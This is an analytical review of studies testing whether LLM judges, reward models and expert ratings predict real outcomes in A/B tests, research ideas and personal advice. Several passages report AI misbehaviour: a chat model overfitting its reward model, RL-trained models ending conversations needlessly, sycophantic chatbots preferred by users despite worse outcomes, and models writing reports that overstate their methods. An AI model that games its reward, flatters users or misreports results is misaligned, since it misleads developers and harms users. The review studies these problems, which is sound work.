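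If the company accepts a 10% risk, it ships any change with an eval effect above 2.94 without an A/B test. It drops any change with an effect below −3.02, where the chance of a benefit is under 10%, and tests everything in between. In the example, the company ships 14% of changes and drops 6% under this rule, so four out of five changes still need an A/B test.

The savings are modest for an R² of 0.6, which means a correlation of 0.77, about as high as the best results for rater accuracy in the DPO experiment with human votes. With an R² of 0.3, the shipping threshold rises to 4.84 points and fewer than 3% of changes ship under the rule. Halving the eval's standard error also helps, lowering the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36.

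The rule also requires past changes to resemble the next one. Suppose a record mixes small prompt edits with major model upgrades. The upgrades raise both the eval score and the online outcome, while the edits raise neither, so the two measures correlate across the whole record even if the eval predicts nothing within each group. Schultzberg gives an example in which each group has an R² of zero and the combined record has an R² of 0.81. The same effect made Landesberg's judge look good across prompts when it was poor within them. In a simulation with one predictable and one unpredictable class of changes, a rule fitted to both was meant to limit mistakes to 5%, but 10.6% of the changes it shipped from the unpredictable class were mistakes.

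Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested several headlines for the same article on randomly assigned readers. The sample had 183 interventions, each a switch from one headline to another. For the eval, GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times from 0 to 100 on how clearly it told readers what they would get, rather than withholding the point to make them click. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

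The eval and online effects were measured reliably (reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74), but the corrected R² was only 0.023. Under the fitted rule, a headline would have shipped only if its score rose by more than 134 points. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so all 183 headlines would have gone to an A/B test.

I wouldn't conclude much about LLM judges from this example. A headline can win clicks because it withholds what the judge rewarded, and a judge asked which headline would attract more clicks might have done better. The example shows that a company can measure an eval precisely and still learn almost nothing about its users from it. It is also reassuring that the rule called for tests when the relationship was weak.

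### Auditing the changes that skipped the test

Once a company uses such a rule, it stops running A/B tests on the changes with the highest scores. It still sees outcomes for changes with eval effects between −3.0 and +2.9, but those data can stay the same even if high-scoring changes stop producing benefits. Schultzberg proves that anywhere from 0% to 100% of the changes above the threshold could be harmful, and no test on the remaining data could reveal the share.

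High scores are also the most likely to mislead, because teams work to raise them (Goodhart's law). Schultzberg simulated this by making online effects decline once the true eval effect passed 2 points. The simulated company still shipped about 19 of every 150 proposed changes, and 31% of those were useless or harmful, compared with under 6% before the decline and a promised maximum of 10%. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

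The remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that score above the threshold. Because the sample is random, it represents all the changes above the threshold. In the running example, the sampled changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 points on average, and a persistent shortfall means the rule has stopped working. When 40% of shipped changes were audited this way, the monitor detected the break in 96% of runs, after a median of 3.5 rounds, each with 150 proposals. An audit needn't delay a release, since the company can ship the change to most users and keep a small group on the old version.

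*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on successive versions of a deployed chat model, describes an apparent case of overfitting to a reward model. Successful versions had won 50% to 65% of comparisons scored by the reward model on user traffic. Version 12 won 70.7%, but engagement fell in its A/B test. A rule that shipped every version above a threshold win rate would have passed version 12 by the widest margin. There was a warning sign before then, as its win rate on internal traffic, under the same reward model, had dropped to 43.7%. The developers now treat unusually high win rates, or a wide gap between the two figures, as a sign of overfitting.

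### Predicting the winners of web-page tests

Some companies sell forecasts of A/B tests. The customer supplies screenshots of two versions of a web page, and a model predicts which will win. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) tested such forecasts on 330 past A/B tests from the case library of an agency that helps websites turn visitors into customers. Dooskin works for Squoosh, which sells these forecasts and so had a commercial interest in the result. The study still reports many failures, and its researchers set the hypotheses and pass marks for most of its own experiments in advance.

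Accuracy is a poor measure here because the new version won 76% of the decisive tests in the library. Teams build new versions that they expect to win, and agencies like to display their successes. On libraries of this kind, always picking the new version is right about 75% to 85% of the time. That rule is useless, since a company following it would adopt every change it thought of, and its Cohen's kappa is zero. Dooskin cites much lower success rates at Google and Bing, where 10% to 20% of experiments improve their main metric.

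The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, voted 16 to 20 times on each pair of screenshots, with the order of the images balanced across the votes. Its kappa was 0.141 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.248), slightly better than chance. Dooskin recalculated the statistics of the original tests and found that 44% of the recorded winners came from differences that weren't statistically significant. On the significant results alone, kappa was 0.108 (interval −0.049 to 0.264).

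If the non-significant labels were merely noisy, we would expect the judge to do better without them, but it did slightly worse. Dooskin takes this as a sign that the judge's choices reflect the same folk wisdom about what ought to win as the agency's. The drop is far too small compared with the intervals to show this by itself, but agreement between judges is better evidence. Gemini 3 Flash and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, and two versions of the prompt agreed at 0.88, while each of these judges agreed with the actual outcomes at only about 0.2.

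The judges make largely the same mistakes. Dooskin estimates that 16 votes from one judge carry about as much information as two independent votes. Using the larger model didn't help either.

The most promising result came from having the judge abstain unless at least 80% of the votes favoured one version. The judge then chose a version in 49% of the tests, and its kappa on significant results rose to 0.311, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.555. This was one of four settings Dooskin tried, so luck may have contributed.

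A follow-up covered 109 tests that had not been used to calibrate the rule. It counted only unanimous votes, a stricter rule than the one that produced the 0.311, and found a kappa of −0.100 on 33 calls. The new version had won 31 of those 33 tests. The judge wrongly picked the old version in six of those 31, and wrongly picked the new version in the two tests that the old version had won. It was right in 75.8% of its calls, while always picking the new version would have been right in 93.9%.

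The sample included only two wins for the old version, so the −0.100 is weak evidence about the judge's true skill, and Dooskin classifies the result as inconclusive. But no new data has yet confirmed that confident calls are valid, the claim that matters most to the company's product. The judge's unanimous calls matched those from an earlier run in all 31 tests that both had called, so it was perfectly consistent on those tests even though its validity was in doubt.

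People did no better than the AI judge. Fifteen practitioners with at least two years of A/B testing experience each judged 50 of the tests with significant results, and the old version had won half of these. They were right 48.5% of the time, with a kappa of −0.03, and their confident answers were no more accurate than the others. Yet they agreed with one another at 0.53. Because this sample was balanced and the experts couldn't abstain, their score isn't directly comparable with the judge's 0.311. Their result still suggests that screenshots contain little of the information that decides these tests, and that a judge trained to agree with experts would learn little about which page wins.

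### Results from companies' own products

The evidence is more favourable when a company trains a rater on data from its own users. In the strongest example, the Meta study, Li and colleagues trained a model on logged conversations with an AI assistant to predict whether a user would return for a new session within six hours. To evaluate a new version of the assistant, they had it write the next reply in a fixed set of 4,832 conversations and compared its average score with the control's. They then used a regression fitted to past experiments to convert the score differences into a predicted change in engagement over seven days.

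They froze this system and applied it to eight later experiments with 113 comparisons between a candidate and its control. They summarize the results with F1, which combines the share of the system's predictions that the A/B test confirmed with the share of significant effects that the system detected. The calibrated system reached 81.1% and never predicted a gain where the test found a significant loss, or the reverse. The raw scores reached 34.3% and predicted the wrong direction 31 times.

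The raw scores had reached 75.8% on an earlier set of 286 comparisons, which included data used to develop the system. They were therefore useful on that set but badly misleading on a new batch of changes. Only the scores that Li and colleagues had calibrated against online results remained useful.

Every prediction predates its experiment, which makes this better evidence than most. But the 113 comparisons are not independent, because some share an arm and all come from eight experiments. Li and colleagues also chose their analysis after the outcomes were known. Agreement was lower when the candidate and the control belonged to the same tier of capability, which is where a team most needs help choosing. Engagement is also a doubtful measure of benefit, since some people return within six hours because the first answer didn't work.

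*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), a production study cited by Schultzberg, compares changes in judge scores directly with business outcomes. The team deployed about ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries at Nubank. LLM judges checked conversations for specific failures, such as not verifying what the customer had said. The business outcomes were a satisfaction score, based on how willing customers were to recommend the service, and the share of customers who needed no human help.

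Versions with fewer judged failures had more satisfied customers. The two versions with the largest reductions in judged failures, about 20 to 25 percentage points, gained as much as 37 points in satisfaction, while one version with hardly any reduction gained almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. They conclude that offline improvements will carry over to production.

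A strong correlation was easy to get because the versions differed so much in what they could do. The baseline could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, while later versions could track a card and order a replacement. Almost any sensible judge would prefer an agent that can do the job, and so would customers. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that the judges could tell which of two similar prompts was better. The team had also used the scores to exclude unpromising versions, so it is unknown how customers would have reacted to the versions that the judges scored lowest.

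Results from Nubank's other agents show why the relationship between judged failures and satisfaction may not transfer. For debt management, judged failures fell by only 3.5 points, while satisfaction rose by 40. For credit limits, failures on two of the criteria fell by about 15 and 11 points, but satisfaction rose by only 4.5. Each agent had its own criteria and baseline, so a company couldn't use the ratio between the two changes for one agent to predict the gain in satisfaction for another.

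*A/B Agent* (2026) reports some of the highest correlations between LLM scores and A/B results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored proposed product strategies, and its overall score correlated at 0.67 with their online performance. Its score for correctness alone correlated at 0.74. The strategies addressed different scenarios and objectives, so these correlations may partly reflect that some scenarios were easier to improve than others.

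A rater can also predict its outcome correctly and still mislead developers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers used a reward model to predict whether users would react to a message with "love", then trained a chat model to raise that predicted chance. They ran an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with moderate training and 28% with aggressive training, in the order the reward model had predicted. But the aggressively trained version also began ending conversations unnecessarily. It would still have won the A/B test, because the test's outcome measure, love reactions, did not penalize this behavior.

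Offline scores can miss a large effect when it comes from the rest of the product. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a tool that suggests code as programmers type. Its developers kept the model fixed but stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing, which would not have changed the scores from a rater that judged only the model's output. With this change, programmers dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions.

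### Recommenders, and explanations of what they recommend

Recommender systems choose the videos or products a user sees. Developers usually evaluate them offline by hiding some of a user's past choices and checking whether the system can recover them. But users could only choose from what an earlier system had shown them, so a new system gets no credit for finding something they would have liked but never saw.

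In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation*, Que, Jin and colleagues (2026) had an LLM read each user's history and decide whether each recommended item suited that user. They used these decisions to rank recommendation models, then compared the ranking with rankings from two unusually complete datasets. In KuaiRec, about 1,400 users gave feedback on all 3,300 videos. In Coat, 290 shoppers each rated 16 randomly chosen items of clothing.

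The judge ranked the models much more accurately than the usual method, which tests them on hidden past choices. For the top 20 recommendations on KuaiRec, the judge's rankings had a correlation of 0.88 with those from the complete data, compared with 0.36 for the usual method. On one measure for Coat, the usual method ranked the models almost in reverse, with a correlation of −0.78, while the judge's correlation was 0.74. The comparison covers only about eight models, so the 95% interval around the 0.88 is roughly 0.45 to 0.98. Some of the judge's other rank correlations were much lower, down to 0.21.

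Random or complete exposure removes the bias from earlier recommendations, which is one of the main reasons to run an A/B test. But it doesn't show how people respond when a live product gives them these recommendations. The study also provides cross-system evidence, since it ranks different models rather than following changes to one product.

Other researchers have used LLMs to simulate users. Bonin, Heuillet and Durand (2025), in *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*, had models choose between whole playlists or lists of news articles on a user's behalf. They checked the choices against measures calculated from logged data, not against live tests, and recommend the method only for deciding which systems to put through a real A/B test. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, work out when researchers could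 use simulated users to estimate a change's effect on real people. Researchers must calibrate the simulated outcomes on human data and assume that the calibration still holds for the new comparison, but the outcomes needn't match human ones exactly.

Netflix has tested LLM-approved text on a very large audience. Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, generated short messages telling members why they might like a title. LLM judges checked each message against three required criteria. The system sent failed messages back for revision up to three times and dropped any that still failed.

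In a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of Netflix members, the group that saw explanations watched 0.2% more content that was new to them than the group that saw none. It also had 0.3% more sessions in which the member found something to play. Both effects were statistically significant, and Kong and colleagues consider them meaningful for a single feature at Netflix's scale.

Netflix's A/B test is good evidence that the explanations helped a little, but it doesn't show that higher scores mean larger benefits, because every explanation in the test had passed the judges and the control group saw none. The same gain might have appeared if Netflix had shown the first draft of every explanation. Kong and colleagues describe high agreement with human labels as necessary, though not sufficient, for explanations to benefit users. The test doesn't show that it is necessary.

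To test the judges themselves, Netflix would have to show some members approved messages and others unfiltered drafts. If Netflix didn't want to show people text that a judge had flagged as inaccurate or offensive, it could remove those messages from both groups and randomize only whether the judges' stylistic criteria are applied. This would show whether members respond to the differences in quality that the judges detect.

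## Rated research ideas compared with what happened when they were carried out

Testing a research idea usually takes months, so researchers mostly judge ideas by reading proposals. Language models can write hundreds of proposals for one research goal, and developers of automated research systems often let another model pick the best. Very few people have checked such ratings by carrying out the ideas.

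### Forty-three ideas, rated twice

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) ran the first large check of this kind in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. The raters were human experts rather than AI, and the criterion was expert reviewers' scores of the finished work. The study matters for AI raters because developers use expert opinions like these to train or check them.

The ideas came from an earlier experiment by the same team. Specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, wrote some of them, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, wrote the rest. All the ideas were new ways of prompting a language model. They covered seven topics, including factuality, coding and safety, and each had to be feasible within three months. Experts who didn't know where an idea came from scored it from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, expected effectiveness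 and overall quality.

For the follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited researchers, asked which topics they preferred, and gave each a randomly chosen idea from those topics, so that people couldn't pick the ideas that looked best. Forty-three researchers finished, 19 with a human idea and 24 with an AI idea. Each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know the source of the ideas, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews.

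| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on every measure as proposals, but lower on every measure as finished projects. The AI ideas' scores fell by 1.0 to 2.0 points, while the human ideas fell only on the overall score. The AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant on all four measures. The reversal is less certain, because none of the final differences between AI and human ideas is significant when each idea counts once.

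Neither group did well. On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 3 is a clear rejection at a major conference, and 4 is still a rejection.

### Could something else explain the drop?

The researchers who carried out the ideas might have made them worse. Si and colleagues limited this risk by letting them change experimental details but not the proposed method, and by reviewing every change. The researchers made an average of 3.1 changes to AI ideas and 2.9 to human ideas. Reviewers rated the two groups of projects about equally faithful to the original proposals, at 6.42 out of 10 for AI ideas and 6.48 for human ideas.

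In six ideas, all from AI, the researchers replaced the planned human evaluation, often by experts or native speakers, with automatic scoring to save time and money. The first reviewers of one of these ideas were excited about it largely because of its planned study with native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished paper counted the switch to an LLM judge as a weakness. But leaving out all six ideas hardly changes the result. The overall score of the remaining AI ideas fell by 2.01 points, compared with 1.98 for all 24.

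Researchers also spent less time on AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 on human ideas. That could have hurt the results, although reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups. Some people may also have stopped sooner because their idea was failing.

The two rounds also had different reviewers, with some overlap. The human ideas kept their scores for novelty, excitement and effectiveness, whereas a panel that was simply harsher should have lowered both groups' scores on every measure. Harsher marking might explain the human ideas' 0.6-point fall in the overall score, and perhaps a similar amount of the AI ideas' 2.0-point fall.

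Reviewers applied different standards to proposals and finished projects. Many who read proposals assumed the method would work. One wrote that the idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Reviewers of finished projects nearly always considered how well the method had performed. They also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable metrics and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of proposals had rarely mentioned.

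This probably explains much of the drop, but the drop isn't an artefact. The first scores largely reflected how good a paper would be if the method worked, and anyone deciding where to spend 100 hours also needs to know how likely the method is to work.

### What an AI rater would learn from these experts

Si and colleagues also correlated the ideas' scores as proposals with their scores as finished projects, which gives validity coefficients for the experts themselves. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among AI ideas and 0.16 among human ideas. For effectiveness, it was 0.17 among AI ideas and 0.02 among human ideas. AI ideas rated more exciting as proposals tended to be rated less exciting as finished projects (−0.32), though with 24 ideas this could easily be chance.

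The coefficient for overall quality, averaged over the two groups, is about 0.02 (95% interval roughly −0.30 to 0.33). The experts may have had more skill than this suggests, because both sets of scores are noisy. If each had a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.33 would correspond to a true one of 0.66. However, noise does not explain the AI ideas' larger drop well, because random errors mostly cancel in a group's average.

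An AI rater that reproduced the experts' first scores perfectly would pass any test of agreement with them, but its validity here would be only about 0.02. It would also have scored AI ideas 0.8 points higher overall than human ones, whereas the human ideas scored 0.6 points higher once the projects were finished. A policy trained on such a rater might learn to propose ambitious studies with native speakers, which impress readers even if nobody runs them. The gap could be larger or smaller for today's models, or for research on topics other than prompts.

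AI judges can also rate untested ideas above tested ones. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, used 26 pairs, each with an idea its authors had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge that read only the text rated the rewrite higher in ten pairs, and giving it access to the literature didn't prevent this. Some of those rewrites might have worked better, so the ten choices aren't proven mistakes, but the judge had no experimental evidence for them.

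### Training a rater on results instead

Developers can train a rater on experimental results instead of expert opinion. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. The rater reads a description of both methods and predicts which one did better on more of the paper's benchmarks. Both results come from the same paper because settings often differ between papers.

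The rater was GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs of research ideas and combined with a tool that searches earlier papers. It was right on 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right on about 51%.

If a paper was in a model's training data, the model could repeat the reported result instead of predicting which method won. To prevent this, every test pair includes at least one idea published after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. The search tool returns only papers from before that date, and the descriptions leave out all results. People also checked the test pairs against the original papers in four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

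Tests like this go out of date as models are trained on more recent papers. The researchers left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because its training data ran to November 2024, and the training data of newer models probably includes many of the papers in the test.

The scoring is also unusually strict. The rater sees each pair twice, with the order reversed, and gets no credit if its answer changes. A rater that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that guessed once per pair and kept its answer would score 50%. Wen, Si and colleagues describe untuned models as no better than random guessing, but a model that scored 51% might have been right fairly often and lost points by changing its answers.

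### How the experts did

Wen, Si and colleagues also asked 25 NLP researchers to judge 45 of the pairs, with five people on each topic. The researchers' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the AI rater was right on 29 (64.4%). If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about 14% of such comparisons, assuming the two sets of judgments are separate samples. The study is therefore only modest evidence that the AI rater is better than experts.

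It is stronger evidence that experts find this task hard. Even the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, reached only 60% accuracy. The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would produce. They matched the majority vote of their own group 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match theirs 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards the majority.

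Accuracy on pairs can be converted into a validity coefficient r. If quality and errors are normally distributed,

accuracy = ½ + arcsin(r) / π

The experts' 48.9% corresponds to a correlation of about −0.03, close to the 0.02 in the study with 43 carried-out ideas. The AI rater's 64.4% corresponds to about 0.44, and its 77% on the full test to about 0.75.

The 77% might partly reflect shortcuts. Authors usually publish a new method because it beats older ones, so a rater could do well by guessing which idea is newer. Wen, Si and colleagues found that the rater was about as accurate when the newer idea lost as when it won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't mislead it much either. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts suggested by a language model, such as favouring more specialized ideas. The rater may use some of these features, but it doesn't depend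 on them, since its accuracy averaged 81.3% when the shortcut pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser.

Ideas that fail completely rarely appear in conference papers, so the test mostly compares methods that were good enough to publish. A laboratory, however, would want a rater to reject bad ideas before anyone tries them.

The most relevant test used 33 unpublished ideas from Si and colleagues' research project, each paired with the baseline it was supposed to beat. The rater picked the winner in 21 of the 33 pairs, or 63.6%, with a 95% interval from about 47% to 78%. The paper doesn't give the share of ideas that beat their baselines. Since most of the ideas that were carried out got low scores for effectiveness, always picking the baseline might have done just as well.

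### A smaller model, and later papers

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) tested much smaller models on the same task. It used 11,488 pairs of ideas from Papers with Code, a website that collected benchmark results. For each pair, the models predicted which idea would do better on a single benchmark. Under the same strict scoring, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B scored 77.1% on the test pairs and GPT-5 scored 61.1%.

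The training and test sets contained different ideas but covered the same years, so the models could have read about many of the results. A second test used only papers from 2024 onwards, in fields other than NLP. The same fine-tuned model scored 45.7%, the best variant 49.1% and GPT-5 46.0%. All three did better than independent random guesses, which would score 25%, but the large advantage from fine-tuning disappeared. Both the field and the dates changed, so either could be responsible.

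Newer methods tend to win on leaderboards, and the fine-tuned models seem to have learned this. Nearly all of them were strongly biased towards newer ideas on the easiest pairs. The variant that did best on the later papers sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates.

On the test pairs from Wen, Si and colleagues, Mule and colleagues found that the same variant scored 67.5%, well above the 51.4% for untuned GPT-4.1 but below the 77% for the fine-tuned version. So small models can learn something about which methods work, but it is still unclear how well this carries over to new research.

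### When the answer key is expert opinion

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

At first, the researchers' preferences matched those of colleagues only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept only judgements that a researcher was confident about after the discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least 2 points. They estimate that another researcher would match the label 77% of the time on the remaining 92 pairs.

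The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. The others did no better than chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were then among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Fable 5 matched only 48% when it was set to reason less before answering. Guessing on 92 pairs can score anywhere from about 40% to 60%, so the benchmark can't rank these models reliably.

The models erred partly because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. That implies it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question.

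Nobody has carried out these proposals, so a model's disagreement with the labels may be an error or may reflect something the researchers missed. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models, which couldn't search the web, had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

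Using the recorded discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 23% of the disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, and another 21% to differences in how the researchers weighed a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty. Experiments could settle the first kind of disagreement but not the second. Expert labels therefore seem a reasonable way to check whether a rater can recognize research worth doing, but a poor way to check whether it can predict what will work.

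*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI proposals with later research, though it too depends partly on expert forecasts. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from literature published no later than 2025, and the benchmark scores how closely they match 2026 papers in the same fields. The proposals often had the same tasks and methods as the human researchers' papers but rarely the same concrete approaches.

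In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals below the 2026 papers, with the largest gap on expected success. In the study by Si and colleagues, by contrast, experts had expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones. The human ideas in *IdeaTaste* had an advantage because they came from projects that had already produced a publishable paper. A proposal that matches no later paper isn't necessarily bad, because a field can overlook a good idea.

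### Models that report on their own experiments

Even after an experiment has been run, a rater can misjudge the idea if it relies on someone's account of the results. For example, a model might invent a training method, test it, and write a report that makes the method sound better than it was.

Using such write-ups as the criterion would introduce criterion contamination, since a rater that tends to overrate proposals may be just as likely to overrate write-ups. Measuring the trained models directly avoids this.

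### Citations

Citations are a convenient criterion because they exist for almost every paper and nobody has to rerun an experiment. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project posted on LessWrong in 2025, tested whether models could predict citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. The models read summaries of papers and ranked the papers in pairs. Models near the frontier were quite bad at predicting which paper would gain citations faster. *TastyBench* concludes that the models don't have superhuman research taste, but adds that citations are probably a flawed measure of it.

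That suspicion is reasonable because a paper on a crowded topic has more potential readers who might cite it, and researchers cite some papers only to criticize them. A careful study that shows other laboratories an approach doesn't work may get few citations because nobody builds on it. Wen, Si and colleagues treated the name of a famous laboratory as a false clue that a good rater should ignore, but it may help predict citations because well-known authors attract more readers. A rater could therefore predict citations well by recognizing popular topics and famous names, without being able to tell whether a paper's method works.

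## Rated advice compared with what happened to the people who took it

Most studies of advice ask people or models to score it as soon as they have read it. Researchers seldom find out what happened afterward, such as how a job application or a difficult talk with a sister went. Research ideas are easier to follow up because they lead to results that other people can inspect.

Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) ran a careful study of this kind in *When AI Gives Advice*, using 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline. For each post they collected the top-voted comment and another popular one, and had GPT-4o and GPT-5 each write a reply. The raters were 161 people who said they worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling, personal training and human resources. The researchers call them experts but concede that they may not technically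 be. Each rater read two posts and scored the four replies to each, without knowing who had written them, on six statements, such as that the reply was likely to be effective. The task took a median of about 21 minutes.

Both models scored higher than the top Reddit comments, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on almost everything. Raters then ranked the four replies twice, first by overall effectiveness and then by long-term benefit. For the second ranking, they had to imagine that the person followed the advice consistently for a few months. The models' lead over the Reddit comments was wider in that ranking.

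The second ranking is the study's closest measure to an outcome, but its instructions assume away much of the difficulty, because people who ask strangers for help with self-discipline usually have trouble doing anything consistently for a few months. The raters were supposed to consider motivation but could only guess at it, just as reviewers of research proposals had to guess whether the experiments would succeed.

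The rankings also depended on what raters were asked to judge. In a second study, 49 raters compared edited replies. Reddit comments revised by a language model ranked first for overall effectiveness, while GPT-4o replies revised in the same way ranked first for long-term benefit. Length may have influenced the raters too, since the revised Reddit comments averaged 317 words, compared with 113 for the originals. Nobody in either study acted on the advice, so there is no way to tell which ranking better predicted outcomes.

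### A trial with 2,302 people

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed up with participants after they had talked to an AI. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 British adults in July 2025. Each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine randomly assigned groups discussed a personal problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete actions, or included personal information about the participant. The ninth, a control group, talked about hobbies.

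About 95% of the participants came back two to three weeks later. In the advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. The chatbot had also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them.

The researchers combined 90 questionnaire items into a single well-being score. Right after the conversation, the change in this score was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03), so talking about a problem made people feel slightly worse than talking about hobbies. At follow-up the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Scores of this type usually have a standard deviation of about 1, so any lasting advantage of advice over a chat about hobbies was tiny.

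The trial shows less about whether following the advice helped. In the advice groups, the well-being of people who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than that of people who didn't. Suppose that the advice caused all of this, and that following hobby suggestions does just as much good. Only 16 more people in every 100 followed advice in the advice groups than in the hobby group, so the expected difference between the groups is

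0.16 × 0.11 ≈ 0.02

The interval around the measured difference easily includes that value. The trial also lacked a group that had no conversation, so it can't show whether either kind of conversation is better than none.

General well-being is also an incomplete measure of whether some of this advice worked. A teacher who asked how to become an accountant might enrol on the right course within three weeks but feel no happier.

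### What the ratings in that trial predicted

Participants had rated the advice right after the conversation, so this trial has both ratings and outcomes for the same advice. They rated how concrete, safe and surprising the advice was, how valuable it was to them and to others, and whether they intended to follow it. In a model that included all these ratings, intention best predicted whether people followed the advice, with each extra point nearly doubling the odds. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that surprised them. The other ratings, including the advice's value to the participant, did not detectably improve the prediction.

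The value ratings may still have been useful. Someone who thinks advice is valuable probably intends to follow it, and the effect of the value rating then appears in the model as an effect of intention.

Following advice is also different from benefiting from it. LLM judges scored the transcripts for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Overall sycophancy didn't predict whether people followed the advice, but in an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery. A developer who validated a rater against whether users follow the advice might reward flattery. It would be more useful to compare the ratings with the later change in well-being, but Luettgau and colleagues don't report that comparison.

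Another rater in the trial, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, checked every message for harmful advice. The system replaced flagged messages before participants saw them, so the trial could not test whether those messages would have led to harm. The model was trained on professionals' ratings of example advice, and it separated safe from harmful examples with 96% accuracy. The professionals had agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.11 and 0.35 depending on the field, before the researchers dropped the least consistent graders and the most disputed examples.

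After a manual review, the researchers judged 0.09% of the chatbot's messages potentially harmful. No participant received those messages, so the trial can't show whether they would have hurt anyone. Similarly, a company that never tests the product changes its rater approves can't know whether those changes work.

### When users prefer the adviser that leaves them less satisfied

The clearest case of ratings and outcomes moving in opposite directions is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an AI designed to agree with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

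People who used the sycophantic AI found the conversations more helpful than those who used the neutral one, and intended more strongly to act on the advice. But over the three weeks they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The effect was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Training a model on these preferences would move it towards the style with the worse outcome.

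Social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, though it was preregistered. It also measures a side effect of the conversations rather than whether the advice worked. For example, someone could take good advice about a landlord from a flattering chatbot and still come to find their friends less understanding.

Ratings can also rise without any sign that the advice has improved. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had no personal information. Whichever version they used, people rated the chatbot as more competent and useful over the five days. If familiarity is the reason, a company that compares a new chatbot with one its users have had for a week will tend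 to underrate the new one.

Akbulut and colleagues measured "advice uptake" by asking participants how much they agreed that they would act on the chatbot's advice from that day. On the first day, agreement was 0.34 to 0.39 points lower on a seven-point scale in the two personalised groups than in the group without personal information. They also measured how comfortable people felt asking others for advice afterwards, but not whether the chatbot's advice had improved any relationship.

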